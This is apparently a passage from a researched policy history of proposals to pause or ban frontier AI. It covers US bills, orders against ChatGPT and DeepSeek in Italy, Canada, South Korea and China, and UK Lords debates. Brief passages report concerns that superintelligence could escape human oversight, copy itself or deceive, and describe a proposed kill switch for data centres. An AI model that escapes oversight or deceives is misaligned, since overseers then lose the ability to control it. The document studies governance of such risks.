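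In April 2024, Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King came closer to a working mechanism by proposing rules for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (AGORA, 2024) would have required developers to notify the government before a training run, but not to ask permission. Developers would have needed a licence before release, and the licensing body would have considered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. Low-risk models could have been released as open source, while riskier ones might have been limited to vetted customers.

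All four senators welcomed AI development in their statements, so stopping it would have defeated part of their purpose. Romney wanted safeguards "without hampering American innovation", and Moran wanted American companies to keep a competitive edge over adversaries, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Jack Reed's office.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, told the senators it was "heartened" by their framework (MIRI (2024)), which it considered one of the first in Congress to tackle extreme risks directly. The institute repeated its warning about human extinction in the same comments, so encouraging a licensing plan that fell well short of a halt hardly meant it had changed its mind.

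In December 2024 the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, turned the framework into a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). It would have worked as follows:

1. A new office in the Commerce Department designs a test that measures how far a model helps someone create a weapon or cyberattack, compared with what that person could do without it.
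2. The developer runs the test before release and sends in the results.
3. The office may open a review, which it must finish within 90 days.
4. The official in charge may prohibit the release if the developer has not done enough to reduce the risks.
5. The developer can ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

Under the bill, anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to ten years. The bill took a threshold-and-safeguard approach, but an official rather than the company would have judged the safeguards. The prohibition covered only giving outsiders access to a model, so a company could still have trained a dangerous model and used it internally, which California's SB 1047 would have restricted. The bill also dropped the earlier duty to notify the government before training. The senators introduced it on 19 December, and it lapsed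 about two weeks later when that Congress ended.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their second plan, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), on the day Newsom signed SB 53 in California. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a testing programme run by the Energy Department and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that refused could not release its model and would be fined at least $1 million a day.

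A company that cooperated would face no such barrier. The department would give it a formal report on the risks, but the bill would not let the department block a model because of the findings. The Energy Secretary would use the results to recommend permanent rules to Congress, possibly including licensing. The department would also have to propose options for "preventing or managing" superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The senators named nationalisation as one option. They were therefore prepared to have officials study a halt, but not to order one. The bill's last recorded action was its referral to committee on the day it was introduced, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

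### A moratorium on regulation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. That month he also issued an order to promote innovation by reducing regulatory burdens on AI. The administration's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, published that July, promised to remove rules that slowed AI companies but also called for testing frontier models for national security risks.

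In the first half of 2025, Congress argued over a moratorium on state AI laws, not on AI development. Republicans put a ten-year bar on state AI regulation into their budget bill. The bar was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and Trump's technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors (Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*).

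Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator who worried about children's safety online, first agreed to a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws, but the deal collapsed during the voting. She then sponsored an amendment with the Democrat Maria Cantwell to remove the measure, and the Senate passed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. Cantwell defended state laws that target robocalls and deepfakes, and hoped for a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership", as quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill*. The vote protected the states' power to regulate AI and is not evidence of support for pausing AI development.

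The White House kept trying to limit state AI laws. Trump's December 2025 order targeted them, and in March 2026 his administration sent Congress recommendations for a single federal approach, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### The return of federal safety review in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would restrict its Mythos Preview model because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. The announcement alarmed some federal officials. On 2 June Trump signed an order setting up voluntary early government review of the most powerful models. The order rules out using the review to create "mandatory governmental licensing", as quoted in NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

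The president withdrew an earlier draft of the executive order on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese competitors. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the draft would have asked developers to share models up to 90 days before release, and that the signed version cut this to 30. If he thought a voluntary 90-day review endangered the American lead, he is unlikely to have accepted a six-month pause in training.

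Company frameworks also appeared in federal draft legislation that summer. The "Great American AI Act", a discussion draft from California Republican Jay Obernolte and colleagues of both parties, would require large developers to hire government-licensed auditors. The auditors would check whether a developer follows its own framework and whether the framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Federal and state attorneys general could seek injunctions, and fines could reach $1 million a day (*GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Representative Obernolte's office).

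This would be stricter than SB 53, which leaves the quality of a framework to the company. However, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would also override for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. *The FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill dated July 2026, also includes a legal definition of "frontier AI framework". Congress thus had draft legislation that followed the path from company policy to national law Hubinger had described nearly three years earlier.

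### Bills for a pause

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, announced the first of two bills for a halt. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. Sanders's office called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

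The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* quote the March 2023 letter, including its request for governments to "institute a moratorium". They also quote remarks by Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that they would support a pause or slowdown if other countries joined. The findings do not mention scaling policies.

Construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, protecting workers from displacement, and preventing new data centres from raising electricity bills or worsening climate change. Those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. Meanwhile, the United States would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

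The moratorium would limit how fast companies' computing power grew, but they could still train models in their existing data centres. It was a slower and broader measure than the six-month pause, and safety was only one of its purposes.

The Associated Press judged the AI Data Center Moratorium Act unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, according to her office (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

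Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* argued against the bill to readers who already fear AI catastrophe. It claimed that an American moratorium would push computing power, money and talent into countries where voters have less control over AI. He wrote that an international treaty would solve this, but that negotiating one would take far longer than passing a domestic law, and politicians facing elections would choose the faster option. He was not persuaded by the export ban, because supply chains can move and many chips are already abroad.

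Leicht also doubted that an unpopular pause would make milder safety rules look moderate. The Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the bill within hours, and between them called it "idiocy" and "China First". Leicht expected other moderates to condemn it as an easy way to show that their own plans were not hostile to technology. Hawley expressed some sympathy with the sponsors' concerns.

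Leicht preferred to start with transparency rules and whistleblower protection, then add independent audits, then pass targeted laws where the audits found problems. This is the clearest argument in the federal debate for safeguards instead of a pause, but Leicht is a commentator, and he bases it on foreign competition and political feasibility. He does not argue that companies' own policies have made a halt unnecessary.

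The second bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Sanders announced it on 3 September and published it on 23 September with Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

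Developers would then have to submit their plans to the department before starting work, and get its approval before releasing a model, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Sanders and Casar's pause would therefore lead into a licensing system much like the one senators had discussed in 2023.

The bill also used capability thresholds, but it would ban anyone from building a system with "precursor characteristics" of superintelligence, such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify itself. Anthropic's 2023 policy instead required stronger safeguards for a model that substantially helped someone build a biological weapon.

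Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Violators could get up to 20 years in prison. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Common Dreams reported that on the day Sanders announced his bill, two House members, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, introduced a much milder one that would have the government publish voluntary guidelines for AI agents.

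Sanders returned to the subject in a Senate speech around the start of December. He called AI a "national emergency" and said he would "rather be safe than sorry", according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026).

### Calls for a deal with China

Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate limits on AI with President Xi Jinping, including a ban on superintelligence. His bill would have the new department help the State Department seek such agreements. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

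Sanders and Casar published their bill in the week of Xi's state visit to Washington. Trump told the UN General Assembly the day before that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Roll Call reported that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wanted an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Steinhauser had called earlier that month for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi. The inspections Khanna wanted could help verify a pause, but would not by themselves require any company to stop training a model.

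### Did scaling policies displace a federal pause?

From 2023 to 2025, a pause got no further in Washington than a question Senator Hawley asked witnesses in May 2023. Senators instead proposed conditional halts or conditions on release. A pause became a live political issue in 2026, when members of Congress drafted one into a bill and other senators felt the need to reject it.

The federal record contains little evidence for the link critics draw between scaling policies and federal policy. The July 2023 commitments and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework came before Anthropic's policy. The reporting duties in Biden's order, both of the Romney group's texts and the 2025 bill do not mention company scaling policies. These later texts all use the figure of 10^26 operations, which the Romney group explicitly took from the order. Federal drafts built around companies' own frameworks appeared only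 in the summer of 2026, after Sanders had proposed a moratorium.

Hawley is the best example for a weaker version of the claim, because the idea that safeguards could replace a pause may well have influenced him. In May 2023 he asked whether a pause would help people develop safety standards, and by September he was proposing licences. But senators had been discussing licences before he asked his question, and his plan put an independent regulator in charge, whereas a scaling policy leaves the company in charge. His sympathy for the 2026 moratorium's sponsors also suggests that he was still open to stronger measures after proposing licences.

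Neither administration is on record as citing companies' safeguards as a reason to reject a pause. From the Pentagon in May 2023 to Trump in 2026, officials repeatedly cited competition with China, a concern strong enough to shorten even a voluntary review. Without scaling policies, the Biden administration would probably still have chosen testing and reporting, since the companies had agreed to much of that in July 2023, and Trump would still have opposed a pause.

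When Sanders proposed a moratorium in March 2026, the bill's sponsors took their evidence from the 2023 letter and executives' warnings, not from Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause. The timing could still support the critics, because the end of the companies' best-known promise might have made room for a demand that governments act. Congress had the letter for three years before a senator wrote its request into a bill.

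## Orders to stop an AI service in Italy, Canada, South Korea and China

On 30 March 2023, the day the White House press secretary avoided taking a position on a pause, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there the following night. According to the Associated Press, the head of NetBlocks, which monitors internet access, called this the first time a democracy had restricted a mainstream AI platform nationwide. The order showed that a public authority was willing to stop an AI product quickly.

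### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Ten days earlier, a bug had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. After reading about this in the press, the data protection authority, usually called the Garante, opened an investigation. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, list what it found:

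- OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting and using their data.
- It had no proper legal basis for using that data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- Nothing checked users' ages, although OpenAI's own terms set a minimum of 13.

The Garante relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets a national authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. Its president, Pasquale Stanzione, issued the order himself under an emergency procedure, and the full board ratified it on 8 April. The newspaper Il Foglio (2023) remarked that the order had reminded the public that Europe's data protection law already contained rules for AI.

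Stanzione told Italian state television that he had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter because "it's not clear what aims are being pursued" by AI developers. So a supporter of the pause had the legal power to block the best-known AI product in his country, and he used it the day after the letter became public. But the letter probably did not cause the order. In February the Garante had already barred another chatbot company, Replika, from using Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Mukherjee, Pollina and Coulter report in *ChatGPT maker to propose remedies over Italian ban* that, a week after the ChatGPT order, the Garante said it had no intention of putting a brake on AI development.

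The Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, is independent of the government, and the deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, called its decision "disproportionate" (as quoted in *Italian minister says country's ban on ChatGPT is excessive*). The order is therefore not evidence that Italy's ministers wanted to stop ChatGPT.

### The conditions for ChatGPT's return

OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April and offered to cooperate. Six days later the authority agreed to suspend its order if OpenAI met seven conditions by the end of the month, which Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) sets out. OpenAI had to:

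1. publish a notice explaining how it used people's data to train its models;
2. give people in Italy, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a way to object;
3. let them correct false information about themselves, or have it erased if correction was technically impossible;
4. show users the notice before they registered;
5. stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
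6. let users opt out of that training if it chose legitimate interest;
7. ask users their age and turn away those who were too young.

Two more conditions had later deadlines: a plan for checking ages properly, and a public information campaign agreed with the Garante.

Several of these conditions concern training, but none stops it. The fifth changes the legal justification for using people's conversations but lets OpenAI keep using them, and the company chose legitimate interest as its justification. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT was back in Italy on 28 April, four weeks after going offline.

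For its information campaign, OpenAI bought newspaper space and gave an interview to *La Repubblica*, and the Garante objected that the company had not agreed any of this with it beforehand (Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024)). In that decision the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, but the Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the temporary block had more effect than the fine, because OpenAI changed its product within weeks.

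The Garante's block was much like the halt in a scaling policy, since OpenAI had to stop until it had put safeguards in place. But it came nearly six months before Anthropic published its policy. Regulators have long suspended products until the maker fixes them, so a "stop until safe" rule in a later law need not have come from an AI company.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

DeepSeek's chatbot reached millions of people within days in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind it how they handled personal data. They replied that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. The Garante found that registered users in Italy could still log in through the website. On 30 January it ordered an immediate and "definitive" limit on processing Italians'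 data (Garante, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*).

The Garante again acted on privacy grounds. DeepSeek published its privacy policy only in English, did not give a legal basis for each use of data, stored the data in China and had not appointed a representative in the EU. The Garante did not mention what DeepSeek's models could do. It set no conditions for the service's return, but it kept the investigation open and could still change its decision.

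The outcomes seem to have differed because OpenAI negotiated while DeepSeek denied that the law applied. In March 2026, Cross-Border Data Forum described the DeepSeek ban as still in place. A month later Italy's antitrust authority, a separate body, accepted binding commitments from DeepSeek to warn users better about false answers (Reuters' *Italy closes antitrust probes into AI firms after commitments on ‘hallucination’ risks* (2026)). The ban could not stop people from obtaining the models, because DeepSeek had published their weights for anyone to download.

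### Where a regulator did stop training

Ireland's data protection authority came closer to halting AI training than Italy's did. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train language models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. Meta resumed the plan in May 2025 with clearer notices and an easier way to object. In August 2024 the authority went to the Irish High Court to stop X from letting xAI's Grok chatbot train on European users' posts, and X agreed to stop permanently.

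Both cases, which Cross-Border Data Forum describes, concern one source of data. Meta and xAI could keep training models of any power on everything else. Still, a regulator got a large developer to delay one kind of training for eleven months without any new AI law, because the training used personal data, which the GDPR already protected. The March 2023 letter asked for a pause because of what a model might be able to do, which the GDPR does not cover.

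### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The Canadian government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, nine months before the letter, as part of the larger Bill C-27. Under the bill, the minister of innovation could order anyone responsible for a "high-impact" system to stop using it or making it available, if there were reasonable grounds to believe that its use created a serious risk of imminent harm. The minister could delegate this power to a new commissioner who, as the law firm Blakes explains, would work inside the ministry, unlike Canada's independent privacy commissioner.

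In November 2023, four weeks after the Bletchley summit, the minister proposed extensive amendments. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) incorporates them into the text of the bill. Under the amended version, a company would have had to assess foreseeable harms, adopt safeguards, test whether they worked, and have a qualified outsider check its compliance before making a general-purpose system available for the first time.

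The amendments would also have required operators to halt a general-purpose system under certain conditions. An operator that suspected the system had caused serious harm, or that the safeguards against serious harm were failing, would have had to investigate. If the suspicion proved right, the operator would have had to "cease the system's operations" until better safeguards were in place, report to the commissioner, and notify the commissioner when it restarted the system. As in a scaling policy, the company would have judged for itself whether the conditions were met.

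The resemblance is limited, because the duties applied to every general-purpose system, whatever its capabilities, and harm meant injury, damage to property or economic loss to an individual. The halt also did not cover training. The 2022 text had counted people who design or develop a system among those responsible for it, but the amended version applied only to systems and models that someone had made available and to the operation of systems in use.

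The bill never became law because Parliament had not passed it when the session ended in January 2025, which killed all unfinished government bills (KYE Protocol's *AIDA — Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*). Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had just announced that he would resign, so the immediate cause was unrelated to AI.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea enacted its AI Basic Act in January 2025, eight months after it co-hosted the Seoul summit. The law took effect on 22 January 2026, so the government could not use it during 2023 to 2025 (Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026)). When South Korea's privacy regulator got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads in February 2025, it was acting to protect personal data, as the Garante had.

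The Act singles out "high-impact" AI, which it defines by use in areas such as energy supply, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, hiring and loan decisions, and biometric analysis in criminal investigations (CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025)). Separately, developers of very large models must assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life and report the results to the science ministry. The implementing decree's criteria for these models include a cut-off of 10^26 training operations, the same figure used in Biden's 2023 order.

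South Korea's science minister can investigate after a complaint or if he suspects a breach of the transparency and safety duties, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. If he finds a breach, Article 40 lets him order the company to stop or correct it. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which is a small sum for a frontier developer.

This is the only law discussed here that clearly follows the threshold-and-safeguard approach, and it is a weak version. The company must manage its risks above the threshold, but no level of danger requires it to stop, whereas Samsung and Naver had promised in Seoul to halt under certain conditions.

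Even so, critics thought the law too strict. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from an American think tank that promotes innovation, called the compute thresholds "blunt". The government largely sympathised with the critics. Its science minister reaffirmed in April 2025 that he wanted minimal regulation (International Trade Administration (2025)), and the ministry later promised a grace period of at least a year before any fines (MSIT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*). Since the ministry was hesitant to collect even a $20,000 fine, it was not likely to order a halt to training, with or without scaling policies.

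### China's rules on generative AI

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023, five weeks before Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued them with six other agencies. Providers whose services could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Article 21 covers violations that other laws do not already punish. The authorities can warn the provider and set a deadline for correcting the violation. If the provider refuses, or the violation is serious, they can suspend the service. The Cyberspace Administration can also have foreign services blocked.

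The Measures' rules on training cover only the data. Developers must use lawful sources, respect intellectual property and get consent for personal information where the law requires it. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory may train a model of any power if it keeps the model in-house.

Article 14 requires a provider that finds its service producing illegal content to stop producing it and fix the problem, which can even mean training the model further.

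### Halting a product and halting training

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Does it reach training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, under the GDPR | Unlawful use of personal data | Data protection authority | Only training on personal data |
| Canada's bill (lapsed) | Serious risk of imminent harm from a high-impact system | Minister, or a commissioner inside the ministry | No, only use and supply |
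| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Breach of the Act's duties | Science minister | Safety duties cover very large models, but there is no power to forbid a training run |
| China's Interim Measures | Serious breach, or refusal to correct one | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Rules on training data, but suspension applies to services |

The 2023 letter was about systems that were not yet on sale and had not broken a law or injured anyone, so no regulator could have used these powers against them. The EU's power to withdraw a general-purpose model also applies only to models already on the market, whereas the shutdown capability in California's SB 1047 would have covered training too.

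OpenAI could satisfy the Garante by cutting off Italian users while continuing to serve users and train models elsewhere. An Italian, Canadian or Korean order to stop training GPT-5 would have been hard to enforce on computers in the United States. Of the four countries, only China was home to several developers near the frontier.

### Whether scaling policies played any part

Three of the four powers to halt an AI service are older than the first scaling policy, so they cannot be based on it. The GDPR dates from 2016, the Canadian bill from 2022, and China's rules from the summer of 2023. Canada's amendments and South Korea's law came later and could have borrowed from scaling policies, but neither uses capability thresholds. The amendments have the "stop until safeguards work" structure, but regulators such as the Garante already worked that way. South Korea's law has a threshold based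 on computing power, as in Biden's order.

The public record does not show that a pause was put to the decision-makers in any of these cases. Stanzione's signature comes closest, but he signed as an individual and his office had no power over training as such, so an unconditional pause remains at "raised by outsiders". Three of the countries adopted withdrawal powers, and the fourth drafted them into a bill.

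No official in the four countries is on record citing companies' safeguards as a reason not to stop training. The Garante said in April 2023 that it did not want to slow AI development, and China exempted unreleased models that July, both before scaling policies appeared. After they appeared, Canada narrowed its bill to systems on offer, and critics who think the policies displaced a pause could point to that timing. But the bill's power to halt systems had covered only their use and supply since 2022, when the bill still applied to developers.

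These cases support the critics on one point. Ministers often treated a halt as impractical, but OpenAI obeyed Italy's order within two days, which makes it harder to blame the neglect of a pause on a general reluctance to interrupt AI companies. The interruption was easy, however, because the order rested on an existing law, the breach was simple to describe, and OpenAI could remedy it in four weeks. A regulator who wanted to stop the next generation of models would have had none of these advantages, and the regulator who had signed the letter did not try to stop them.

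## The campaigns to prohibit superintelligence and the UK government's answer

In the autumn of 2025 campaigners asked governments to ban superintelligence, a kind of AI system that nobody had yet built. The Italian and Chinese regulators could suspend a service that people were already using, but they had no power to impose such a ban.

### What the campaigners wanted

More than 300 prominent figures, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly in September. They wanted governments to agree on international limits to prevent unacceptable AI risks. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who joined the call, told the House of Lords that these limits included a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that this could be done safely and the public strongly supported it (Hansard (2026)).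 The Statement on Superintelligence, which followed in October, sets the same condition. Baroness Foster said in the same debate that by late January 2026, 800 prominent figures and more than 100,000 other people had signed a statement calling for such a ban.

Unlike the signatories of the 2023 letter, the 2025 campaigners appealed directly to governments, wanted to stop only superintelligence, and set no end date. Their demand was milder in the short run, because companies could keep training ordinary frontier models, but it would become much stricter as models approached superintelligence.

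ControlAI spent its first campaign, in 2023, trying to keep scaling policies out of the Bletchley texts. By 2025 it was proposing a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, a ban on certain dangerous capabilities, licences for advanced AI, and a requirement that developers show a system is safe before deploying it. In the week of 11 December 2025, the number of British lawmakers backing its campaign passed 100, according to California Insider. One was Viscount Camrose, who as a Conservative minister had replied to the July 2023 Lords debate without mentioning a pause.

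The statement these lawmakers signed was milder than ControlAI's programme. In the text, which lgonza and a co-author reproduce in a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the lawmakers warn that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". They ask the UK to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which the governing Labour Party made in its 2024 manifesto. They do not ask for a ban or a pause. A signatory could be content with a law like California's SB 53, so the figure of 100 does not measure support for prohibition.

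### Two debates in the House of Lords

Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened the first debate on 8 January 2026 with a speech that ControlAI had helped him prepare. In July 2023 he had feared extinction but asked only for audits and similar measures. This time he wanted the government to recognise superintelligence publicly as an extinction threat, prevent anyone from developing it in the UK, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief, a site that republishes parliamentary records. Another peer in the debate quoted the 2023 letter and its call for a moratorium on the next generation of AI.

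The minister answering that debate did not respond directly to Fairfax's three requests. He said that most AI should be regulated at the point of use, meaning that existing regulators would oversee its use in their own sectors. A peer interrupted to ask whether this gave the developers of general AI a "free pass". The minister replied that the government had to be careful about the level at which it regulated, and was still working out which was best. Near the end he said, "Safety is not about stopping progress," which was the closest he came to giving a view on prohibition.

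Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked more directly what plans the government had for an international moratorium on developing superintelligent AI. Ten peers spoke before the minister, and about half of them favoured a moratorium.

Hunt argued that companies were racing because each felt its rivals were racing, so only an agreement covering all of them could slow them down. He thought even the military powers had a reason to join, since no country wants to lose control of its own weapons and infrastructure. He pointed out that governments had agreed to nuclear arms reductions during the Cold War and to the Chemical Weapons Convention in the 1990s. He also cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said at Davos the week before that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same.

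Hunt's other precedent was the committee on human embryology that Mary Warnock chaired in the 1980s. It proposed that scientists should not experiment on embryos older than 14 days, at a time when they could keep one alive for only two days. The limit was in place long before anyone could break it, and Hunt wanted the same for superintelligence. Baroness Harding had raised this example in the Lords earlier that week but had drawn a more cautious lesson from it, that a similar commission should settle the ethics.

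Other supporters based their case on the size of the risk. Lord Strasburger called a moratorium with binding international regulation "our only hope", however hard it would be to agree and enforce. He noted that the aviation industry would not tolerate even a 1% chance of catastrophe. The Bishop of Hereford wanted a moratorium until developers could build wisdom and care for others into machines, along with a safe way to shut them down.

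### Objections to a moratorium

Lord Tarassenko thought nobody could enforce a moratorium, a view he formed after talking to colleagues at the government's AI Security Institute and at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research. Lord Patel agreed that moratoriums do not work and preferred regulation that left room for medical research.

Lord Markham, a Conservative, thought superintelligence would need far fewer resources than a nuclear weapon and be much easier to hide. Building a nuclear weapon takes enriched uranium and enormous facilities that other countries can see, he argued, and North Korea still managed it. In the first debate, another peer had argued that governments could monitor and control work on the most advanced systems at several points, because those systems depend on chips made with scarce, specialised machines and installed in massive data centres.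 The two peers disagreed about how much computing power superintelligence will take, and neither offered evidence.

Markham also feared a one-sided moratorium. He said that whoever built superintelligence first would probably "take all", and he worried more about North Korea or al-Qaeda doing so than about the West. But Hunt had asked for an international moratorium. Markham's objection applies to that only if some countries or groups would cheat and the rest could not catch them, so it again depends on enforcement.

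Baroness Neville-Jones, another Conservative, granted that a moratorium would be "highly desirable" but thought it impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI development while Donald Trump was president and would more likely obstruct countries that tried. Trump rejected global control of AI in a speech to the UN eight months later, which suggests that she judged his position correctly. She wanted Britain to require AI researchers to tell the government what they were working on.

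None of these peers argued that companies' safeguards had made a moratorium unnecessary. Several who opposed a moratorium wanted tougher rules of other kinds. Tarassenko, for instance, suggested that ministers consult on a law requiring companies to open their models to the AI Security Institute, which relied on voluntary agreements.

### The minister's reply

Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior minister for technology, made three points in reply:

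- Existing regulators would oversee most AI at the point of use. The government was prepared to go further, but she could not "speculate" on legislation.
- The AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models in close collaboration with the laboratories, and was distributing £15 million for research on keeping AI under human control.
- Britain had to lead in developing and deploying AI, because its resilience depended on "being competitive in an AI-enabled world". She called this the way to stay "safest of all".

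She never used the word "moratorium" or said whether the government planned one, but her meaning was clear. *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) described the competitiveness argument as a way of dismissing the idea. Her department's secretary of state, Liz Kendall, had said the day before that Britain was "in a race for the future" (*Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, Kendall, 2026).

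Clement-Jones had already answered Lloyd's first point. He said that regulating the use of AI assumes people stay in control of it, and that with superintelligence they would not. Lloyd did not respond to this argument. Her second point did not answer it either, because the institute could only advise and had no power to stop the developer of a model it found dangerous.

Responsible scaling policies did not come up in either debate. On 3 February, Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, told the Lords that leading AI companies had repeatedly made safety pledges and broken them, and asked when the government would regulate (Hansard (2026)). Three weeks later, Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause. The critics of 2023 had expected company policies to reassure politicians, but Berger cited the companies' record as a reason to legislate.

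Lord Leong, answering for the government, came closer to talking about thresholds when he told another peer that the institute tested models "against clear red lines", including the ability to copy themselves and to deceive. He did not say what would happen to a model that crossed one. When Viscount Colville asked whether Britain might copy a Californian requirement to publish assessments of catastrophic risk, Leong talked about skills training and support for small businesses.

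### A power to shut systems down

On 18 March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and colleagues from several parties tabled amendment NC12 to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Sobel drafted it with input from ControlAI. It would let the secretary of state order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, defined as a reasonable likelihood of severe, large-scale harm to human life, serious damage to national security, or widespread disruption of critical infrastructure. The secretary of state would also have to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security" and escape human oversight.

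NC12 would have created something close to what Barnett and Scher call an Off Switch, since its sponsors did not propose using it immediately. It went further than the EU's withdrawal power because a minister who could close a data centre could interrupt a training run as well as a product. The House had not considered it by early May. The bill was still going through Parliament at the end of November, when the government promised its own amendment on a different subject, a review of whether the new rules should cover government services.

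### From "a double betrayal" to "a line in the sand"

Kendall gave the government's plainest rejection of a pause on 28 April, in a speech at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. She said there had been calls, "including in Parliament", to pause AI, and that heeding them would be "a double betrayal" of British talent and British interests (Kendall (2026), in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*). She argued that a pause would signal that the country was closed to new ideas, and that other nations would exploit the technology to Britain's disadvantage. She praised the AI Security Institute earlier in the speech, but did not offer its testing or companies' promises as a substitute for a pause.

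She was arguing against a halt by Britain alone, which campaigners had not asked for. In PauseAI's *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI*, Joseph Miller, the group's British director, replied that no serious advocate wanted a unilateral shutdown. PauseAI wanted an international agreement to pause frontier systems until there was a clear consensus that people could build and govern them safely. Hunt's question in January had also been about an international moratorium.

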